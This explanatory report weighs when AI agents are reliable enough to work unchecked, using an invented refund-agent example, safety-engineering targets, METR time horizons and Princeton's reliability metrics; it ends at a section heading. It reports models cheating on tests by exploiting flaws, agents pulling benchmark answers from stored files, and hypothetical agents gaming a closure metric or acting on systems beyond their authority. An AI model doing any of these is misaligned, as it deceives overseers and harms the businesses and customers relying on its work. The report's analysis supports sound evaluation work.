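# Where AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised: routine errors, rare severe failures and how each is measured

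## What does it mean for an AI system to be reliable enough to work unsupervised?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that acts over many steps through tools such as files, databases, web pages and payment systems. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and move records between systems. In much of this work, a person still checks each result before it takes effect. Work is unsupervised when the agent sends the email, makes the payment or deletes the record without that check, even if someone reviews it later. An agent is reliable enough to work unsupervised if people can stop checking its results before they take effect.

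The question has become practical because agents now finish a good deal of ordinary work. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on over 100 experts, judged that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also called performance "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some tasks that look simple. An employer therefore can't safely infer from an agent's success on hard tasks that it will handle easy ones, as they usually could with a new clerk.

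### An agent that handles refunds

An online shop might use an AI agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks it against the shop's policy, and either sends the money or declines. In the prompt, the agent's written instructions, the shop tells it to refund purchases up to 30 days old, never pay more than $500 without a manager's approval, and change nothing outside the customer's own order. Instruction following means doing the task in the prompt within the stated limits.

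Most of the agent's errors are mundane. It refunds a delivery charge that the policy excludes, or misreads a date and rejects a valid claim. The customer complains, a member of staff corrects the mistake, and the shop loses a few dollars and some time. Such errors are routine failures, which are common enough to count in tests and take little time or money to correct.

Suppose the payment system returns an error and the agent tries to clear it by rerunning the whole day's batch, which pays several thousand customers twice. Or suppose it deletes the table of orders to remove a duplicate record. These are severe failures, errors that do very great harm or can't be undone, however often they happen. Both are also out-of-scope actions, because the agent acted on a system or resource that nobody authorised it to touch. Severe failures and out-of-scope actions don't always occur together. An agent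 can ruin a shop through payments that were each within its authority, or open a file without authorisation and do no harm.

Failures that are both frequent and severe rarely last beyond the first trial, so the ones that cause trouble are severe but rare. Tail risk is the part of the expected harm that comes from these failures. How soon they occur depends on exposure, the number of tasks, queries or hours over which a failure could happen. If an agent makes a severe error once in 50,000 refunds, a shop that processes 200 refunds a month would wait about 21 years on average for its first, while a payment company that processes 200,000 a day would average four a day.

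### When checking is worth its price

Whether the shop should keep a person checking the agent's work depends on how often the agent fails, what a failure costs, whether anyone can undo it, and what the check costs. The figures below for the refund agent are invented but plausible, and for now they cover everything except whether anyone can undo a failure.

| | How often | Cost each time | Average cost per task |
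|---|---|---|---|
| Routine failure | 2 in 100 tasks | $20 | $0.40 |
| Severe failure | 1 in 50,000 tasks | $2 million | $40.00 |
| Check by a person | every task | $2 | $2.00 |

A manager who knows only about routine failures will drop the check, because it costs $2 a task and prevents 40 cents of harm. A pilot would probably confirm the decision, because about 98% of pilots of 1,000 tasks would contain no severe failure. Including severe failures raises the expected cost of unsupervised work to $40.40 a task, which makes the check well worth paying for. Severe failures are 1,000 times rarer than routine ones but account for 99% of the expected loss.

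If checking catches every failure, unsupervised work saves money only when its expected losses are below $2 a task. Routine failures account for 40 cents of that, which leaves $1.60 for severe ones. At $2 million per severe failure, the break-even rate is $1.60 divided by $2 million, or 1 in 1.25 million tasks. The agent in the table would have to fail severely 25 times less often before the shop could save money by removing the person.

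However, no check catches everything. In its guidance on industrial control systems, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that an operator who has to respond to a hazard fails to take the correct action about one time in ten, or at best one time in a hundred if the employer has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Those figures describe people in control rooms, and reading hundreds of mostly correct refunds a day is a different job that perhaps holds attention less well, but they give a rough idea of the effect. If a reviewer misses one failure in ten, severe losses still average $4 a task, and checked work costs about $6.04 a task in all. Missing only one in a hundred lowers that total to about $2.40. Both totals are far below the $40.40 for unchecked work, but at $6.04 the agent may not be worth having.

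Being able to reverse errors can change the answer as much as accuracy can. If the shop could recover 96% of the loss from duplicate payments at no expense, the severe-failure term would drop from $40 to $1.60, and checked and unsupervised work would cost the same. A fresh backup likewise makes a deleted table a nuisance rather than a loss that may close the business.

One weakness of this comparison is that it averages losses, so a single loss of $2 million counts the same as 100,000 losses of $20. That may suit a large retailer with insurance, but a small shop that half a million dollars would bankrupt should demand a rate of severe failures well below the break-even figure. The rate should also be well below break-even when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the risk, such as customers whose data leaks.

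### Assisting a person and replacing the check

People often quote a single success rate for an agent, such as 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent with that rate may be "a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system" if its failures are unpredictable. The refund agent shows how an agent can be both.

Suppose a refund that a clerk handles from scratch costs a shop $8 of her time. If an AI agent drafts the refund, she spends $2 of time reading the draft, and one time in ten she rejects it and does the work herself for another $8. The average cost is $2.80, so the shop saves $5.20 per refund even though the agent is wrong a tenth of the time. The type of error matters little as long as she notices it, because she rejects the draft whether it contains a wrong postage charge or an attempt to rerun the day's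 payments.

Without the clerk, all those errors take effect. If they are all routine, at $20 each, they cost $2 a task, and the shop might accept that. If one error in 5,000 is severe, they cost about $42 a task. The shop can't tell which case it is in from the 90% figure, because it is the same in both.

It also matters whether the failures are predictable. If every error involved an order in a foreign currency, the shop could send those orders to the clerk, and an agent that is right 90% of the time could do most of the work alone. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards body by members of the same research group, gives the opposite example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and refuses it on the other two. The airline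 couldn't send only the failing requests to a person, because they are identical to the ones that succeed.

The submission distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. It attributes programmers' wide adoption of coding assistants, despite their errors, to this kind of review. The distinction is harder to apply in practice. If a clerk approves 500 drafts a day without reading them, the work is effectively unsupervised, even though the employer is paying for a reviewer. The work is also unsupervised if someone only inspects a sample of refunds after payment. Such inspection is a good way to count routine failures but a poor way to stop severe ones, because the damage is done before anyone opens the file.

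For autonomous work in critical infrastructure and other settings where failure could be catastrophic, the Princeton University submission suggests a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, or three to five "nines", and judged in March 2026 that no agent came close. This range is the researchers' estimate, given without a derivation, and like the 90%, it doesn't account for how severe the failures are. An agent that succeeds 99.999% of the time but loses $2 million on each failure loses an average of $20 per task, while one that succeeds 98% of the time and loses $20 on each failure loses an average of 40 cents.

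### How safety engineers set their targets

In aviation and industrial safety, the more severe a failure's consequences, the less often it is allowed to happen. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists an allowed average probability per flight hour for each class of failure in the systems of large airliners.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
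|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed failure rate by a factor of 100, down to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. British regulators working on Concorde derived that last figure from rough estimates. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a target of one per ten million hours for all such causes together. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the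 target equally among them. This limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and it presupposes that engineers can list the conditions. Nobody has such a list for an agent that can run any command on a database.

The FAA does not accept a calculated failure probability on its own either. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and a calculated probability is not a sufficient defense if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Analysts must also look for common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. A refund agent with full access to the payment system would not meet the single-failure requirement, since one bad decision by one model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

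Industry has a comparable scheme in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shut-down equipment and railway signals. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, the strictest, using two measures that people often confuse. Engineers rate a low-demand function, one that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency valve, by the probability that it fails when called on. For a function that acts more often or continuously, they count dangerous failures per hour. Level 4 requires a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, according to the 2010 edition's tables, which the certification firm Intertek (2026) reproduces. The first edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 1998), sets the lower ends of these ranges as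 the best that anyone may claim for a single system.

The refund agent's severe failures should be measured per hour because it never stops working. If it handles 100 refunds an hour, it reaches 50,000 in 500 hours, or three weeks of running day and night. One severe failure in that time is a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ per hour, 200 times the upper limit for level 1, the most lenient grade. This result agrees with the cost comparison. Treating each refund as a demand would wrongly place the agent at level 4, because one severe failure in 50,000 tasks is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per task.

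IEC's overview of the standard (IEC, 2022) defines risk by the frequency and severity of a harmful event, and stresses that a level applies to one safety function, such as opening a particular valve at a particular pressure. Nobody could therefore certify an agent as "level 4" for everything it might do. In the overview's worked example, a hazard would kill one person about every ten years. A safety function that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly. A shop can also reduce the severity of a failure, which is not an option in this example, by using a payment system that refuses any transfer above a fixed sum.

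### The claim about instruction following

Developers work to make each generation of models follow instructions more closely. The claim to test is that this reduces routine errors without a comparable reduction in the risk of rare, severe failures. Buyers may reasonably hope that an agent that makes fewer ordinary mistakes will also make fewer severe ones, but that hope would be misplaced if the claim is true.

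If a new model eliminated the refund agent's routine failures, the shop would save 40 cents a task. But the highest rate of severe failures at which the shop could do without the reviewer would rise only from 1 in 1.25 million tasks to 1 in a million. The case for unsupervised work therefore depends almost entirely on the severe failure rate, which ordinary tests barely measure.

The two rates probably differ, because instructions cover only what their writer foresaw. The shop's prompt, for example, has no rule about rerunning a batch. Conventional engineering has the same problem. In an HSE study of 34 control-system incidents, summarised by IEC, the specification was the primary cause in 44%. Following those specifications more faithfully would not have helped. The sample is small and covers chemical plant and machinery, so it is better evidence that faulty specifications cause incidents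 than of how often they do.

Some severe failures, however, break a rule that the prompt states, and an agent that obeys the $500 limit more strictly will commit fewer of them. In a simulated customer-service test, Rabanser and colleagues found that the most recent models broke such rules much less often and that high-severity violations were rare.

The claim would be refuted if severe failures, measured over the same exposure, fell as fast as routine errors from one generation of models to the next. That still wouldn't settle whether the work can go unchecked, because a model with a tenth of both failure rates would cost the shop $4.04 a task if its work went unchecked, twice the price of the check.

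## How often do AI systems fail at ordinary tasks?

The refund agent's routine failure rate, 2 in 100, is an invented figure. Real agents have no single failure rate, because the same agent may rarely fail on a job that takes a person one minute and usually fail on one that takes a week. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI capabilities, therefore measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so it measures difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

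### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins by timing professionals with about five years' experience on its suite of 228 tasks, under much the same instructions as the agents get. The suite consists of 66 very short software actions, 157 longer tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five research-engineering problems. METR then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

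Next, the agent attempts every task several times, typically six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR looks for the curve that best matches the results. METR (2026) assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since a task of length h gives 1/(1 + 1), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

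T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracket equals 1/4, so a model with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A smaller β means a flatter curve and an even shorter 80% horizon. To measure how much the result depends on which tasks are in the suite, METR randomly resamples the task families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, this procedure gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. An employer who let it do hour-long tasks of this kind unchecked would get a wrong result roughly one time in five. The last model on METR's chart for these 228 tasks is Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at 4 hours.

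These figures are much less precise than they look. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few failures to establish an upper limit. METR (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but none takes more than 30 hours, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable. A few tasks can also change the result substantially. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed the five research-engineering problems.

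### What counts as a failure

In June 2026, METR published three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. They differ only in how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test to pass without doing the task as intended. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as passes gives the highest. The two higher figures are far longer than the longest task in the suite, so they depend on the shape of the curve where METR has no data.

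For unsupervised work, 11.3 hours is the most sensible of the three figures, because a passing score is useless to someone if the job wasn't done. METR can make this correction because software and staff check the attempts for cheating, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them. Few employers check that closely. For example, if a shop measures its refund agent by the share of requests it closes, the agent can score 100% by closing every request without issuing a refund.

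Even with a careful pass mark, a success rate doesn't measure how severe failures are, and an agent that finishes the task may pass even if it did harm elsewhere. Severe failures also have few chances to occur in METR's tasks. One difference METR lists between its tasks and real work, in a list quoted in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, is that very few of the tasks are "punishing". Time horizons therefore measure routine failure.

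### From half the time to almost always

A 50% success rate is too low for an agent to issue refunds unsupervised, so the useful time horizons are those measured at a success rate of 99% or more. The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate them in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take, and that it can't recover from a failure. Engineers call this a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms decay in the same way.

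If the risk per minute is λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without a ruinous mistake is S(t) = e^(−λt). The 50% horizon, T50, is the length at which this chance is one half, which makes λ equal to ln 2 / T50. Substituting that value gives

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The horizon at success rate p is then T50 × log₂(1/p). This is 0.32 of T50 at 80% success, about 1/69 at 99% and about 1/693 at 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

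The table compares this model with METR's curve for Opus 4.6. The 99% and 99.9% figures for METR's curve come from extending its formula, and METR doesn't publish or endorse them. The last column uses METR's refit, which counts every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success.

| Success rate | Constant hazard, T50 of 12 hours | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | METR's curve without failures on short tasks |
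|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | just over 2 hours |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds | about 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 0.4 seconds | about 20 seconds |

The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon more than three times as long as the one METR reports. Mythos Preview comes closer to the prediction, with an 80% horizon of about 4 hours compared with a predicted value of at least 5. Part of the gap arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of its tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Ord's assumption of a constant hazard holds within each group, but across all the tasks the 50% horizon is about 4.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 43 minutes. The ratio between them is 0.17, while the constant-hazard model predicts 0.32. METR found a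 similar mixture with OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed on another third.

Task length is an especially poor guide to difficulty when tasks are short. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly any harder for AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. Ord's formula assumes a constant hazard, so it predicts that an agent with a 12-hour half-life will fail 15 times less often on a 2-minute task than on a 30-minute one. An employer who gives an agent shorter jobs may therefore gain less reliability than the formula predicts. But the improvement in fit came largely from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the pattern may be weaker for the newest models.

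The other part of the misfit may come from METR's curve. One of the main developers of the time-horizon method, writing for METR, concedes that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, because a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. The refit in the last column of the table shows a similar effect. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and the standard curve can fit those failures only by flattening, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR removed these failures, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one.

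Errors in the human times distort the curve further. METR estimates that 80% of experts' guesses are within a factor of four of a task's true length. Correcting for such noise might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Fitting other reasonable curves raises the 80% horizon of recent models by up to 100% and lowers the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both horizons changed that much for Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be close to Ord's 0.32. The 80% row is therefore weaker evidence against a constant hazard than it appears, but the data don't establish a constant hazard either.

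The disagreement matters most at the success rates that unsupervised work requires. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, and METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace. If that is right and an agent's chance of failing stays constant for each unit of task time, it needs a 50% horizon of 693 hours to complete one-hour tasks 99.9% of the time. Starting from 12 hours and doubling every four months, models would reach that in about two years. But METR also tried a curve that never rises above 99.5%, reasoning that agents, like people, sometimes slip on trivial tasks. This curve predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one. If success does have such a ceiling, agents can't reach 99.9% even on the shortest tasks, and a longer 50% horizon won't help unless the ceiling also rises.

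### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

A larger test could in principle measure a 99% horizon, but METR's researcher estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time would fail only about three of them, and a much smaller set might well contain no failures. If each band covered a doubling of length, the range from one minute to 16 hours would need ten bands and some 3,000 tasks, 13 times as many as METR has. People would have to be timed on most of these tasks, and the many very short ones are hard to design and to time reliably.

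The tasks have to be diverse because an agent may fail mostly at a kind of work that the test leaves out. A shop could run its agent on 300 requests to return a pair of shoes and learn almost nothing about how it handles gift cards or disputed payments.

Scoring must also have a lower error rate than the agent. A task may have impossible instructions, or a scoring program that rejects a correct answer. If 2% of tasks have such flaws, a perfect agent scores 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon is zero. A METR researcher therefore wants label noise, the share of results marked wrongly, to be far below 1%.

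Such test errors hide differences between good agents well before that limit. Suppose one agent fails once in 1,000 tasks and another once in 200, a fivefold difference that matters a great deal to an employer. If 2% of the test's tasks are broken and fail every agent, the first scores 97.9% and the second 97.5%. About 20 of every 21 failures recorded for the better agent come from broken tasks. A tester can find these by reading the recorded failures, because there are few of them. Failures wrongly marked as passes are harder to find among thousands of correct passes, and they make the agent look safer than it is.

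The same limit applies to a company's internal pilot. If the clerks who review the refund agent's work wrongly reject one in 100 good refunds, they will record a failure rate of about 1% even for a perfect agent. If they wrongly approve one in ten bad refunds, the rate they record will be too low by a tenth.

### How agents fail at professional work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which most office work lacks. METR also found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for work that depends on reading a screen than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. A refund agent that clicks through a payment website may therefore be much less reliable than you would expect from METR's headline figures, even if the same model writes code well.

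Data from inside AI companies give a more direct view, at least of one kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Even after this rapid improvement, agents failed at more than half of the shorter tasks. Success rates also varied widely by the kind of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

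These figures provide another test of the constant-hazard model. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks should fall to about 21% on tasks twice as long. OpenAI's estimate is 35%. Success therefore falls more slowly than the model predicts as tasks get longer, and rises more slowly as they get shorter. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

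Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart overstate the real 80% horizon at OpenAI by a factor of 33. But METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project may finish it up to ten times faster. This difference in how task length is measured could explain much of the gap, though companies using the agents would still have to deal with just as many failures.

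Models are also weak at judgment. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks relevant to AI research. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Both tests involve research organisations with high standards, so they are weak evidence about refunds or data entry, but they show that even the newest models still often fail at some professional work.

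In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research measured how much damage models did to documents from 52 professional fields over 20-step editing workflows. They paired each edit with an instruction to reverse it, such as splitting a ledger into categories and then merging it again. A faultless editor would end up with the original document, so they could measure damage without asking an expert to judge every version. By the end, even the strongest models tested, including Claude Opus 4.6, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

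The researchers found that the errors were sparse but severe. Many steps did little damage and a few did a lot, so spot checks on single edits could easily miss the worst ones. Even if that loss had been spread evenly, each step would have preserved about 98.6% of the document, which a reviewer who looked at a single edit might accept. The design has limits, since few people reverse every edit they make, and an owner who opened the file halfway through might notice a missing section. The 25% also measures how much of the document changed, not how much harm the changes would do. One wrong digit in a drug dose can do more harm than a ruined layout in a price list.

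OpenAI's GDPval (2025) comes closer to measuring how serious failures are. OpenAI collected tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing legal briefs and nursing care plans, and asked experienced professionals to compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Experts also rated how bad the failure was for GPT-5 outputs that had lost this comparison. They most often chose "acceptable but subpar", but rated about a quarter of the failures as bad and about 3% as catastrophic.

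The 3% is a share of failed outputs, not all tasks. For a model that loses to the human on half of its tasks, that would be 1.5% of all tasks, or 750 times the refund agent's hypothetical rate of one severe failure in 50,000. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because GDPval's experts judged documents that nobody acted on, and a mistake they called catastrophic might be caught before it did any harm. The estimate is also for GPT-5, which is more than a year old, and it is rough, since even 200 failed outputs would include only about six catastrophic ones. Because the experts rated only the outputs that had lost, the 3% leaves out any dangerous mistakes in work they had preferred to the human's.

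## Does an agent that can do a task do it every time?

A success rate is an average over many tasks, so two agents with the same rate can fail in different ways. Suppose an erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest. Both score about 90% on a test that runs each task once. A tester has to run each task several times to tell them apart.

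Researchers summarise such repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and an agent's score on a test is the average over all the tasks. With five attempts, the erratic agent gets a pass@5 of 0.99999 and a pass^5 of 0.59. The steady agent gets 0.9 on both, because extra attempts change nothing. Any agent with a 90% success rate has a pass^5 between 0.59 and 0.9, so these two agents are the extremes.

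The steady agent is easier to deploy because it fails on the same kinds of requests each time, so a shop can send those to a clerk. The refund agent, for example, failed only on foreign-currency orders. The erratic agent can succeed on a request and then fail on an identical one, so a single rerun won't show whether a change to the prompt helped.

The erratic agent's one advantage is that retrying works. If a program can check each result and a failed attempt does no harm, as with code that must pass a set of tests, five attempts leave only one task in 100,000 unsolved. Retrying doesn't help with refunds, because the wrong payment has already gone out.

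### How the Princeton study measured reliability

In a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Rabanser and colleagues tested how repeatable real agents' behavior is. They used twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries.

| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
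| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Results, actions and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when the wording, data format or tools change? | Success rate after the change, divided by the normal rate and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Its own confidence rating after each task, compared with the outcome |
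| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Violations found by another model that reads the record of each run |

The most important consistency metric is outcome consistency. For a task on which the agent succeeds in a share p of its runs, the score is

(2p − 1)²

The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and the airline agent that approved three of five identical refunds would score 0.04. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, because the metric measures only how consistent the results are, not whether they are correct.

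For safety, the researchers multiply how often the agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation)

Severity is 0.25 for a low-grade violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The researchers leave safety out of this score because a good average could hide rare catastrophes, and they recommend treating any drop in safety as a hard constraint.

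The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two tests. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and each have one short correct answer. In τ-bench, the agent works in simulated airline customer service, where it talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. A run passes if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers planned to run each task five times, reword each request five ways, and inject faults into 20% of tool calls. They set the models' temperature, which controls randomness in the choice of words, to zero wherever they could. Results still varied because of small differences in how servers carry out the arithmetic, and an agent at a higher temperature would probably vary more.

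The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were faulty. According to Princeton University's description of the cleaned benchmark, some had wrong answer keys, some required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, and others were ambiguous or referred to dates in the past. Removing them raised the success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78, according to Princeton's page on Google's models. Wrong answer keys can lower predictability because an agent that is sure it was right to refuse a forbidden cancellation looks overconfident when the key marks the refusal as wrong.

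On GAIA, the researchers found that agents could get the answers from a stored file or from copies posted online. They blocked these routes for the final results, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard. They also corrected the formula for outcome consistency, which in an earlier version gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

### Do agents solve the same tasks each time?

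The study found that outcome consistency remained low even in the newest models. The table shows three models on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks, using scores from Princeton University's pages on Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The last three rows are calculated from those scores, which are consistent with three runs of each task rather than five.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
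|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Tasks solved every time | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Tasks solved only sometimes | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Tasks never solved | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Outcome consistency barely changed over two years, but the agents became far more useful. Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks every time, while GPT-5.5 was consistent mainly because it solved the same tasks every time. Counting repeated failure as consistency helps explain the study's finding that smaller models are often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. On this test, newer agents are much more likely to repeat a success. Of the tasks that each model solved at least once, Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 30% every time, GPT-5.2 about two thirds and GPT-5.5 nearly four fifths.

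GPT-5.5 is closer to the steady agent than to the erratic one. It solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, whereas an agent with the same 79.5% chance on every task would solve about 13. But about half of GPT-5.5's 16 failed runs were on tasks that it solved in other runs. A shop could avoid the rest by sending a clerk the two or three kinds of request that GPT-5.5 failed in all three runs, but it couldn't screen out the intermittent failures by type of request.

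Three runs also make an agent look more consistent than it is, because an agent with an 80% chance of completing a task will succeed three times in a row about half the time. Princeton University's page on GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting includes earlier results with five runs per task. The score there corresponds to identical results across all five runs on only 14 of the 26 tasks.

Results varied more on GAIA, where agents can look for an answer in many ways. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 for outcome consistency on Princeton University's GAIA leaderboard, meaning it had mixed results on at least four questions in ten. Google's models scored higher, with 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.84 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On τ-bench, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.86 between the same two models. These gains show that capable models don't have to be inconsistent, though part of the rise follows automatically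 from higher success rates, because an agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to vary.

Agents also vary in how they reach a result. Rabanser and colleagues found that they tend to choose similar actions from run to run but perform them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using the same mix of actions and 0.53 for using the same sequence, where 1 means identical. This variation may be welcome in research or brainstorming, but it is a problem for a refund agent that must check a customer's identity before opening the account, because reversing the steps breaks the rule even if the refund is correct.

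### Reworded requests and broken tools

Customers rarely phrase the same request the same way. To imitate them, Rabanser and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each task with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments while keeping its meaning. The rewrites did not lower GPT-5.5's success rate on τ-bench. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash's success rate fell from about 79% to 70%, so it kept 88% of its original rate. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 69%.

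The researchers suggest that rewording a request affects agents less on τ-bench than on GAIA because each τ-bench request leads to only a few valid actions. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and get further from the answer with each step. If the researchers are right, a shop can make its agent less sensitive to wording by giving it a short list of permitted actions.

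Most agents kept nearly all of their success rate when the researchers renamed data fields, changed date formats, or injected timeouts, server errors and other faults into 20% of tool calls. But the fault test was milder than the 20% rate suggests. In the code printed in the study's appendix, the program that injects a fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery in turn. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The high scores are therefore evidence that agents can handle an occasional fault, but not that they can work through a long outage.

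The robustness score is also of little use for judging a weak agent, because it compares the agent only with itself. Claude 3 Haiku had a robustness score of 0.98 on τ-bench even though it failed four in five tasks.

### Does an agent's confidence predict its failures?

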